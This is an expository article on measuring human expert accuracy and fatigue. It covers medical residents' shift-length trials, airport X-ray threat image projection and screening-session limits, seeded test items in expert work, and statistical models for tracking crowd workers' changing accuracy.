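Libby Zion died in a New York hospital in 1984. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* attributes her death to a junior doctor's fatigue-related error and says many people see the case as a turning point. One death is weak evidence about fatigue, and critics also worried that residents had too little supervision. In 1987, New York State recommended limiting residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch, according to a timeline in ENTtoday, a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors.

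The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American training programmes, limited residents' working hours in every specialty in 2003. Residents could work up to 80 hours a week. *New graduate standards limit residents' hours* (2003) explains that this limit was an average over four weeks. A resident could therefore work 100 hours one week and 60 the next. The ACGME also required one day off in seven and limited shifts to 24 hours, plus up to six more for certain duties.

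In 2011 the ACGME reduced the limit to 16 hours for interns (first-year residents). In 2017 it let interns work 24 hours again, with up to four more for handing over patients. National Law Review (2024) reports that an ACGME task force had concluded that the 16-hour limit did not bring the expected benefits, disrupted teamwork and harmed interns' education. The new rules kept the 80-hour average and the day off, and limited overnight duty in the hospital to every third night (ACGME, 2017).

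### Fewer errors at one hospital

The first of four important trials took place in intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and was published in 2004. Doctors whose schedule included frequent shifts of 24 hours or more made 36% more serious medical errors than those who alternated between day and night shifts of at most 16 hours, according to the summary in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020). A serious error is one that harms a patient or has substantial potential to do so. The hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports 36% fewer errors with the shorter shifts, but the correct reduction is 26%.

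Lack of sleep is a plausible cause. Sleep-monitoring equipment also detected more lapses of attention in interns on the long shifts. Sleep loss has a large effect in laboratory tests. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which residents' performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake.

But when the hospital shortened the shifts, it also added a fourth resident to a team of three so that each doctor's daily workload stayed the same. The trial therefore tested shorter shifts with a third more staff, which many hospitals could not afford. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* points out that the trial was also too small to show whether the long shifts led to more injuries, although there was a trend in that direction.

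### Two national trials

The next two trials randomised whole training programmes and tested the 16-hour limit by relaxing it. In FIRST, described in AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017), researchers assigned 118 general surgery programmes either to the ACGME's existing rules or to more flexible ones. Deaths and serious surgical complications did not change. However, Landrigan and colleagues note that most surgical interns spend only a minority of their time in the operating room, so their fatigue may have little effect on surgical complications.

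The other trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) compared the 2011 rules with flexible ones that set no limit on shift length and no minimum time off between shifts. Both groups kept the 80-hour week. The main outcome was the change in the share of Medicare patients who died within 30 days.

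| Rules | Deaths in the year before | Deaths in the trial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 points |
| Flexible | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 points |

This was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the flexible rules were worse by more than a preset margin of one percentage point, not whether the two sets of rules were equally safe. Mortality improved by about 0.4 points less under the flexible rules, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for this difference was 0.93 points. Because that limit was below the margin, Silber and colleagues concluded that the flexible rules were not inferior.

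The result makes it unlikely that flexible rules caused more than about 9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, but it does not rule out a smaller number. A conventional 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 10 more. The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that longer shifts caused any deaths. Physician's Weekly (2019) quotes an editorial claiming that working flexible hours "does not result in higher patient mortality", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

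Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called the margin unreasonable because it would have accepted a rise in mortality from 12.5% to 13.5%. They had led the earlier Boston research that supported shorter shifts, but their objection is sound, because ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients would be far too many to accept from a change in working hours.

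The trial did not meet the same standard for readmissions within 30 days or unusually long hospital stays. The data could not rule out a worsening of one point or more on those measures, but this does not mean that patients did worse.

### Why mortality can stay level when errors change

Most patients who die within 30 days of going into hospital die of their illness. Suppose residents' errors cause one in 20 of these deaths, killing about 0.6% of all patients. If long shifts made those fatal errors 36% more common, the same increase as for serious errors in the Boston trial, mortality would rise from 12.5% to about 12.7%. That is roughly two more deaths per 1,000 patients, well inside iCOMPARE's margin of one percentage point. Fatal errors would have to become 2.6 times as common to raise mortality by that much.

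Many serious errors also never harm anyone. The Boston researchers counted near misses, such as dangerous mistakes that a colleague caught in time. If tired interns make more mistakes but the people around them catch most of the extra ones, direct observation would show the increase but death records would not. Nor would death records show any extra work that senior doctors and nurses did to keep patients safe.

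The rules also made little difference to sleep. Interns in iCOMPARE slept an average of 6.85 hours a day in flexible programmes and 7.03 hours in standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes, according to Physician's Weekly. The flexible rules allowed long shifts but did not require them, and the standard rules' 16-hour shift limit applied only to interns. Averages do not show whether interns had nights with almost no sleep, but such a small difference suggests that iCOMPARE was a weak test of sleep loss and is better evidence about the effects of relaxing a rule.

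### More sleep and more errors

The fourth trial, ROSTERS, went back to counting errors. Between 2013 and 2017, Landrigan and colleagues studied residents in their second year or later at six American intensive care units for children. Each unit used long shifts for one part of the trial and shifts of 16 hours or less for the other, in random order. The researchers gave each unit four months to adjust to a schedule before collecting eight months of data.

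Doctors followed the residents around the clock for a total of 72,102 hours and recorded suspected errors. Nurses also checked patients' charts. Two other doctors then classified each incident without knowing which hospital or schedule it came from.

| Measure | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
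| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All staff's serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

Residents on the shorter schedule slept more and did better on tests of alertness, as the researchers had expected, but they made serious errors more often. Their error rate was 23% higher before adjustment and 53% higher after adjustment for hospital and trial period (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). Greater fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the residents were more alert.

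Landrigan and colleagues suspected that the cause was the number of patients per resident, which rose by 31%. Residents worked about 10% fewer hours and the units had about 7% more patient-days, but together these changes would account for a rise of only about 18%. Some other change, perhaps fewer residents on the rota, probably contributed.

Serious errors by residents increased at three of the six hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell by 76% at one. The three where errors increased had the most patients per resident on the original schedule, and the one that improved had the fewest. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that initial workloads ranged from four or five patients per resident at one hospital to ten at another. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that safety may decline when an intensive care doctor looks after more than seven patients a day.

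The statistical adjustment for load is much less convincing. When the researchers entered patients per resident as a continuous number, the shorter schedule appeared to reduce errors by 46%. When they divided the same numbers into four groups, the reduction was 26%, and with three groups, errors appeared to increase by 32%. The researchers had only twelve load values, one average for each hospital on each schedule, so they could not reliably separate the effect of load from the effects of the schedule and the hospital.

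The trial's main result shows what happened when these hospitals adopted shorter shifts with the staff they had. The adjusted figure is instead an attempt to estimate what would have happened if the load had stayed the same, which the Boston trial tested directly by adding a doctor.

An increase in errors by other staff complicates the explanation. Subtracting residents' errors from the total in the table leaves 52.5 errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long schedule and 84.2 on the shorter one, a rise of 60%. The trial was not designed to change these staff members' schedules. Overloaded residents may have passed work to nurses and senior doctors or caught fewer of those colleagues' mistakes. The units may instead have been busier, or the observers may have recorded more incidents. The observers knew which schedule was in use, but any who shared the researchers' views would have expected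 fewer errors on the shorter one.

### Handovers and patients per doctor

Shorter shifts add handovers, in which one doctor passes responsibility for a patient to another. The new doctor may not know about a pending test result or a treatment that has failed. In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed over each evening increased at all six hospitals, but errors increased at only three. The Boston trial found fewer errors despite more handovers. Handovers may still have caused some of the harm, especially where doctors did them badly, but they do not explain the overall pattern well.

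Heavier patient loads and more handovers can cancel the benefit of extra sleep. Suppose an intensive care unit has 40 patients and 12 residents, who each work 80 hours a week. They provide 960 hours of cover over the 168 hours in a week, so an average of 5.7 residents are on duty, with 7 patients each. If shorter shifts reduce the working week to 60 hours, only 4.3 residents are on duty, with 9.3 patients each. The hospital would need 16 residents to restore the original load.

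Suppose also that better sleep prevents a quarter of serious errors, and that errors per patient rise in proportion to the number of patients per doctor. Moving from long shifts to shorter ones increases handovers from one to two per patient per day, and the second handover adds 5 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

| Schedule | Residents | Patients per resident on duty | Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days |
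|---|---|---|---|
| Long shifts | 12 | 7.0 | 100 |
| Shorter shifts, same staff | 12 | 9.3 | 105 |
| Shorter shifts, more staff | 16 | 7.0 | 80 |

With 12 residents, the heavier workload cancels the benefit of sleep, and the extra handover leaves patients slightly worse off. With 16, the same shifts prevent a fifth of the errors. Going from 12 residents to 16 is a one-third increase, as was the Boston hospital's increase from three to four.

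The outcome depends on how steeply errors rise with load, which no one has measured well. If a third more patients per doctor increased errors by only 16%, shorter shifts would reduce errors from 105 to 92 even without new doctors. This may be the case in units that start with a light load, which would fit the ROSTERS hospital that improved.

Radiology departments can face the same problem when they replace very long shifts with a separate night team. Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024) found in *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents* that residents at one hospital read 6.6 studies an hour at night and 3.1 by day. The night team was therefore reading more than twice as many studies an hour, and it had less sleep.

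When a deferral system stops sending cases to a tired expert, a colleague or the AI has to handle them. If a colleague takes them, that person's workload increases, and any benefit may disappear, as it did in the example. If the AI answers them, it can fill the role of the extra residents, provided it is accurate enough on those cases. The number of cases the AI takes is a poor measure of how much it relieves the doctor, because removing ten easy cases may save less time than removing one difficult case.

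### Reviews and cohort studies

In *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomised trials. Limiting shifts to 16 hours or less was associated with 16% lower odds of death within 30 days (95% confidence interval 11% to 21%). This seems to contradict the national trials, but the evidence is much weaker because most of the studies were observational and the researchers combined published totals without adjusting for differences between patients.

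Many such studies compare the years before and after a reform, when other improvements in care may also have reduced deaths. Daitch and colleagues tested this by leaving out studies that covered more than five years. The odds ratio for death across all forms of shift shortening in non-surgical specialties then rose from 0.89 to 1.00, which means no benefit. The randomised trials alone also showed no sign that shorter shifts saved lives (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05). The review found no significant effect on complications.

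A smaller trial by Parshuram and colleagues compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules for residents in intensive care. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a French guideline on staffing in intensive care, reports no difference among the schedules in adverse events, residents' well-being or continuity of care.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for doctors than for patients. Daitch and colleagues describe a study by Weaver and colleagues of interns before and after the 2011 limit. Car crashes fell by 24%, injuries from needles and other sharp objects by more than 40%, and lapses of attention by 18%. Other changes over those years may have contributed. The effects of sleep loss may be easier to see in car crashes than in hospital death rates, because no colleague can correct an intern's mistake on the drive home.

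Total weekly hours may matter as well as the length of each shift. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* cites an eight-year study of more than 4,800 senior residents, who reported more medical errors when they worked over 48 hours a week. The risk doubled above 60 hours, a workload the ACGME's rules still allow. Longer weeks give doctors more time to make mistakes, but 60 hours is only a quarter more than 48. However, the residents reported their own errors, and those working the longest weeks may have had the sickest patients.

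## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Researchers spent 72,000 hours following residents to count their medical errors, because a hospital doesn't know in advance which decisions will turn out wrong. Airports can measure performance with less work. Their software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the security officers who read the images (screeners) notice them. Each picture is a seeded target, a known test item placed in real work. Airports call this technique threat image projection.

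### From a planted gun to a performance record

A projection system stores X-ray images of weapons on their own, called fictional threat images. It picks a weapon and a passenger's bag at random and merges the two images. Airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional weapon. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

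The system logs each projected threat as a hit or a miss, and the screener's record is the share of hits over several months. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image-reading test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the images approved for British screening equipment, and the aviation regulator, the CAA, has a process for assessing projection systems from third-party suppliers.

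The records contain much less about false alarms. When a screener rejects a bag with no projected threat, the rejection may still be correct, because the bag may have a bottle of water or a laptop left inside. Buser and colleagues had only total counts of these rejections, so they could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Without one, an analyst cannot calculate d′ or the criterion, and a screener can improve their record just by rejecting more bags.

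A screener who finds 80% of threats and rejects 5% of harmless bags could find 90% of threats by adopting a more lenient criterion, but with the same d′ would then reject about 11% of harmless bags. The real figure may be higher. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that d′ was less valid than a measure that allows the evidence to vary more among bags with threats than among harmless bags. Using their estimate of that difference, the screener would reject about 18% of harmless bags to find 90% of threats.

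Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete images of packed bags, called combined threat images, between the real ones. Airports can check these images beforehand and include harmless bags among them, which lets them measure false alarms.

### Covert tests

Airports also run covert tests in which people carry hidden weapons through security, and the results can look far worse than those for projected threats. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. On average, screeners usually detect between 80% and 90% of projected threats.

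The two results are compatible because the organisers of a covert test choose what to hide and where, while projection software places weapons at random. At the airport in Buser's 2025 study, screeners found the hidden item in 79% of nearly 1,200 covert tests. According to the study's statistical model, a screener with an average projection record would find about 82% of guns in the easiest tests at one checkpoint and 35% in the hardest. A high failure rate may therefore mean that the test was difficult.

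Projection records predicted covert-test results. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. The records therefore seem useful for comparing screeners, or the same group at different times. However, a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

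### Recognisable fakes and familiar weapons

Some projected threats look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. They rated 24% as having visible artefacts, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, and 26% as showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one fault. Faults were far more common when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag or suitcase (8%).

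These figures may overstate how many fakes screeners notice at work. The raters knew that every image contained a projection, and they had just spent an hour learning about artefacts. When asked for a general impression, they rated only 14% of the images as artificial.

Even so, obvious fakes could make a decline in detection look smaller than it is. If screeners always found the one-third of projections that looked wrong, but their detection of the realistic ones fell from 80% to 70%, the recorded hit rate would fall only from 87% to 80%. Both recorded rates would also overstate how well screeners detect realistic projections.

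Screeners may also come to recognize the images in the library. The airport in Buser's study used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images of some 250 weapons seen from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. An average screener saw 345 projections every six months, so a typical weapon would have come up more than once a year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats in general or had become familiar with these weapons. Only a general improvement would help them find a new kind of bomb.

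Immediate feedback carries another risk. A screener who has only encountered projected threats may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system indicates that it added nothing, even though any threat in that bag would have to be real. Frequent covert tests are one way to keep screeners expecting real weapons.

### The 20-minute rule

European law limits how long screeners can read images continuously. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from the research centre that Schwaninger chairs, quotes the rule for cabin baggage. Screeners should "normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing for at least ten minutes, though they can do other work. The cargo clause of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in UK law in January 2023, applies the same limit only when images arrive in an uninterrupted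 flow.

An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the 20-minute limit probably came from vigilance research. It did not come from research on X-ray images, according to their 2023 paper, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. The researchers tested the limit at an international airport by randomly assigning screeners to two groups. One group kept to about 20 minutes, while the other could read images for up to 60 minutes but could stop whenever they felt tired or lost concentration. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the passengers. The final analysis covered 41 screeners and 436,512 images over four months.

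| Average per screener | Up to 60 minutes (22 people) | About 20 minutes (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Projected threats found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags rejected | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The groups did not differ significantly in hit rate, rejections or speed. But with so few people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 4.6 points lower to 4.2 points higher with the longer sessions. A late decline would also have little effect on these averages, because more than half of a typical long session fell within the first 20 minutes.

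Buser and colleagues therefore looked at how hit rates changed within the longer sessions. The effect of time on task depended on task load, the number of images a screener read per minute. The next table shows a typical screener's estimated hit rates around midday, calculated from their model's coefficients. "Low" and "high" load, and "earlier" and "later" time on task, are one standard deviation below or above the average.

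| Task load | Earlier in the session | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The decline at average load was not statistically significant, but the difference in trend between low and high loads was. Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern in 2016 at another workplace, using projection records from sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners read more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed level at lower loads. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite Buser's field study as one of the few conducted in real workplaces, but report only that the two groups did not differ.

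Screeners in the longer sessions also became faster and rejected fewer bags over time, much as breast screening readers do. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort by searching more quickly and judging less often that a bag held a prohibited item. This is hard to confirm without the false-alarm rate, since a lower rejection rate could also mean that screeners were detecting fewer prohibited items.

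The pattern could be count-driven change, meaning that the decline depends on how many images a screener has handled. That number rises faster at high load, so a decline that appears only at high load roughly fits this explanation. Pressure from a growing queue could also explain the decline, because the researchers did not control load, which was highest when the airport was busy. Either way, software that cleared some bags automatically might reduce the decline, unless the remaining bags were much harder to read.

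The benefit at this airport would have been small, because only about 15% of images came at a high load. Differences between screeners also explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, time of day and date combined. An airport would probably gain more from finding out which screeners miss threats than from timing screeners more precisely.

These results do not justify compulsory hour-long sessions, because screeners could stop early. Those who answered a survey said that reading images became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and they considered 32 minutes ideal. CASRA (2023) suggests that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration fades. In the 2020 simulated task, screeners who worked a full hour without a break performed as well as those who took breaks, but they reported more distress.

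### How many seeds reveal a change

Projection records can show how a group performs over months, but a deferral system would want to know how one person is performing now. The number of seeds it needs depends on the size of the change. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

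Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, and n is the number of seeds in each period. The normal-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% chance are 1.96 and 0.84. For hit rates of 90% and 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196. With one seed in every 50 images, each period must contain 9,800 images. The table also gives the hours of reading at seven images a minute, which was about the average rate in the longer sessions of the field study.

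| Hit rate falls from 90% to | Seeds per period | Images per period | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 | 34,000 | 81 |
| 80% | 196 | 9,800 | 23 |
| 70% | 59 | 2,950 | 7 |
| 60% | 29 | 1,450 | 3.5 |

Confirming even a drop in hit rate from 90% to 60% would take longer than any session in the field study. A 20-minute session at this speed contains about three planted threats. A screener with a true hit rate of 90% will miss at least one of the three in 27% of sessions, compared with 49% for a screener with a true hit rate of 80%. A single miss is therefore very weak evidence that a screener is tired.

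Screeners also spend much of their time on other jobs. Those in Buser's 2025 study saw an average of 345 planted threats every six months, and at that rate collecting 196 takes about 15 weeks. If an airport already knows from a long record that a screener normally finds 90% of planted threats, it needs only about 85 new ones to detect a fall to 80%, but that would still take over six weeks. Planting a threat in one image in ten would make this five times faster, but screeners would then have to examine about one bag in ten twice.

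Airports can detect changes in accuracy sooner by pooling data across screeners. If 100 screeners each complete two 20-minute sessions, the first and last ten minutes of those sessions each contain about 280 seeds in total, enough to detect a 10-point fall in the group's average. UK airports screened about 15 million images a month according to the Department for Transport (2016), so seeding one in 50 would provide 300,000 seeds a month and could reveal changes of well under one percentage point. But a pooled estimate describes the average screener, so a system that used it to schedule breaks would treat someone who tires after 15 minutes the same as someone who can concentrate for an hour.

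Comparing screeners with one another also takes many seeds. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable as a first indication. Scores used for decisions that affect someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which required an average of 214 seeds, and ideally above 0.9, which required 481. In the final half-year, when high hit rates left little difference between screeners, 0.9 would have required 728 seeds, more than any screener had seen. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had already found cabin-baggage records too unreliable for this purpose, possibly also because hit rates were so high.

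### Whether seeding keeps screeners alert

Airports plant fake threats in X-ray images partly because people tend to miss rare targets, and real bombs are extremely rare. Planting makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback, which may motivate them. At a rate of one image in 50, however, threats are still as rare as the tools that Fleck and Mitroff's observers often missed when they could not correct their answers.

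Screeners reject about one bag in nine, so they are not in the habit of clearing every bag. The greater danger may be that they stop looking for particular kinds of threat. In Becker's experiments, planting one letter did not help people find another, so a library of planted images dominated by certain weapons might help screeners find only those weapons. About 60% of the images in the libraries that Buser and colleagues describe were bombs.

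Projection records cannot show whether seeding improves detection, because an airport that stops seeding has no hit rate to compare. An airport could instead run covert tests at checkpoints with different seeding rates. Finding an improvement in detection from 80% to 85% would take about 900 covert tests at each rate. The airport in Buser's study would have needed roughly six years to run that many.

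### Seeding in other expert work

Screening software can easily add a fictional gun to the X-ray image of a bag and remove it seconds later. Planting a cancer in a radiologist's workload is harder because it also requires an invented patient, as it did for Evans and colleagues in Boston. They planted fewer than four cancers per radiologist, which was enough to estimate the group's miss rate but not any individual's.

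Measuring individuals would be slow and might change the behaviour being measured. A radiologist who read 5,000 women's mammograms a year, with one planted cancer for every 50 women, would see 100 planted cancers a year and take about two years to reach 196. The planted cancers would also raise the prevalence of cancer from 0.8% to 2.7%, which could make the radiologist more willing to recall women.

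The NORAD study, which seeded live radar traffic with simulated aircraft, had only 16 operators, so it too could show more about the group than about individuals. A pathology laboratory that reads slides on screen could plant old cases, but like a radiology service, it would face the problem of invented patients and false reports. A social media company could more easily reinsert posts that several moderators had already judged, much as companies plant check questions for crowd workers. A moderator who reviewed 500 posts a day, with one test in every 50, would complete 196 tests in about four working weeks. The company would need to choose posts with a clear right answer, and moderators' accuracy on those might not reflect their accuracy on doubtful ones.

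Unlike ordinary cases, seeds can be sent to an expert even when the AI in a deferral system is handling all the real work. They could show whether the tiring expert in the earlier 100-case example had recovered over lunch. But by the same formula, distinguishing that expert's lowest accuracy (78%) from the highest (92%) takes about 98 seeds in each period, and the whole session had only 100 cases.

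## Tracking the changing accuracy of crowd workers

Planted tests arrive too slowly to show how one airport screener or radiologist is performing today. Companies that prepare data for machine learning can measure accuracy more easily because they often pay several people to label the same image or sentence. On crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, one worker may answer hundreds of these short questions in an hour. Researchers can estimate each worker's accuracy by comparing the workers' answers, even when nobody knows the correct ones.

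### A fixed accuracy for each worker

Many of these methods build on the work of Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate how often people made errors in patients' medical records. Their model gives each worker w a table of probabilities, called an error matrix:

P(worker w answers k | true label is c) = e_w[k, c]

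For a yes-or-no question, a worker's error matrix contains their sensitivity and specificity, so it separates misses from false alarms. The calculation usually starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It then alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. The first step estimates each worker's error matrix from the current best guesses about the true labels. The second uses those matrices to improve the guesses, giving more weight to accurate workers. Toloka's documentation for a modern version, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes both steps.

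Suppose one worker, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, and two others, who are right 70% and 60% of the time, say no. If yes and no are equally common and the workers err independently, the first answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of yes, and the other two together give odds of 3.5 to 1 against. The combined odds are 9 to 3.5 in favour, so the probability that the answer is yes is 72%, even though most of the workers said no.

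The model assumes that each matrix stays the same. If a worker is right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 70% in the second, it will estimate an accuracy of 82.5%. It then treats each of the worker's answers as evidence at odds of 4.7 to 1. The correct odds are 19 to 1 in the first half and 2.3 to 1 in the second, so the model gives too little weight to the earlier answers and too much to the later ones.

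A simple way to track a worker's changing accuracy is to estimate it from recent answers only. An estimate from the last 20 answers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which could hide a substantial decline. Using the last 100 answers roughly halves the error, but the worker may have been tired for most of them before the decline is detected.

### Accuracy as a hidden state

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, treated accuracy as a hidden quantity that drifts from one step to the next:

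xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the worker's state at step t, and εₜ is a random change, equally likely to be upward or downward. Donmez and colleagues estimated the state with a version of a particle filter, a method that represents an unknown quantity by a large set of guesses. Before each answer, a particle filter moves every guess by a small random amount, since the worker's state may have changed. After the answer, it gives more weight to the guesses that made that answer likely, then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to those weights.

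For example, suppose there are only three guesses about a worker's accuracy, 90%, 80% and 60%, with equal weight. Their average is 76.7%. If the worker makes an error, the weights become proportional to 10, 20 and 40, and the average falls to 70%. A correct answer would have raised it to 78.7%. Errors are less common than correct answers, so they move the estimate further.

The size of the random change determines how quickly the estimate responds. If it is too small, the estimate will be slow to fall when a worker tires, and if it is too large, a couple of chance errors will lower the estimate too much. The uncertainty grows while the worker's answers are not observed. With a typical change of one point per step, drift alone adds about 5 points of uncertainty after 25 steps and 10 points after 100.

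Donmez and colleagues used their estimates to choose whom to ask next. They report that this method predicted the true labels better than asking everyone and taking the majority answer, and that it tracked workers' accuracy quite well without known answers. But Jung, Park and Lease (2014) say in *Predicting Next Label Quality* that the work relied entirely on simulation. If the simulated workers' accuracy drifted as the filter assumed, the good results are only weak evidence that the method would work with real workers.

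The filter also assumes that every worker's accuracy changes by the same typical amount, and that the designer knows this amount. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) notes that such assumptions are hard to check because few real datasets record when each person gave each answer. A random walk does not model workers tiring or recovering after a break, so the filter can track a decline but cannot predict one.

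### Fresh or tired

A hidden state can also have just two values. Suppose a worker is right 95% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired, and that there is a 10% chance that the worker is tired at the start. After each checked answer, the odds change as follows:

odds of tired after = odds of tired before × P(result | tired) ÷ P(result | fresh)

An error multiplies the odds by 6 (0.30 ÷ 0.05). A correct answer multiplies them by about 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95), so it takes six correct answers to cancel one error.

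| Results so far | Chance the worker is tired | Expected accuracy on the next item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 92.5% |
| One error | 40% | 85% |
| Two errors | 80% | 75% |
| Two errors, then six correct answers | 39% | 85% |

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a deferral rule would keep sending cases to this worker after one error and switch to the AI after two.

These figures leave out the chance that the worker tires or recovers between answers. Suppose a fresh worker has a 1% chance of tiring after each item, and a tired one has a 9% chance of recovering. After two errors in a row, the estimated chance that the worker is tired is 78%. If nobody checks the next 20 answers, the estimate falls to 18%, entirely because of the assumed recovery rate.

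Hard items can distort the filter's estimate more seriously. Suppose both errors were on blurred images that a fresh worker gets wrong 40% of the time and a tired one 50%. Each error should multiply the odds that the worker is tired by only 1.25, so the two together should raise the probability from 10% to 15%. A filter that ignores difficulty would still put it at 80%. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let a worker's accuracy depend on the item, but to describe differences in expertise rather than fatigue.

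Deferral makes this problem worse because the system tends to send people the cases that are difficult for the AI, and many of these are also hard for people. If a run of hard cases makes the expert look tired, the system may start sending only easy ones. The expert then makes fewer errors and appears to recover, even if the expert has not changed.

"Tired" in this example just means less accurate, so the filter cannot tell which of the causes of decline is at work.

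### Predicting the next label

Jung and colleagues tried to learn each worker's pattern from real data. They illustrate the idea with two workers who each get five out of ten labels right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob gets most of the early ones wrong and the last four right. A fixed accuracy of 50% describes both, but Bob's next label is much more likely to be right. Their model has two equations:

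xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

P(label t is right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−xₜ))

The second equation turns the hidden value x into a probability, so an x of 0 means 50% and an x of 1 means 73%. The number φ describes how one label's quality relates to the next. A value close to 1 produces long runs of good or bad work, zero means the quality of one label doesn't help predict the quality of the next, and a negative value produces alternation like Alice's. Setting φ to 1 and c to 0 gives the random walk that Donmez and colleagues used. When φ is between −1 and 1, x instead settles around c ÷ (1 − φ).

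For Bob, Jung and colleagues suggest c = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and a starting x of −1. Without random changes, x then becomes −0.8, −0.62 and −0.46 (they mistakenly give −0.5 for the first value). His chance of being right rises from 27% at the start to 39% after three steps, passes 50% at the seventh and levels off at 73%. The same c and φ could describe a worker who starts at 88% and declines to 73%, so the model can represent tiring as well as learning.

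Jung and colleagues used data from 63 workers (elsewhere they give the number as 73) who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Each worker made at least 20 judgements, and the average was 163. They fitted the model to each worker's first ten judgements and then predicted, one at a time, whether each later judgement would be right. The comparison method made the same predictions from the worker's accuracy on all judgements so far.

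On a score that penalises confident wrong predictions, the model did better than the comparison method for all but seven workers. When the model made no prediction for labels whose chance of being right was close to 50%, its accuracy rose from 65% to 82%. The comparison method gained nothing from skipping uncertain cases.

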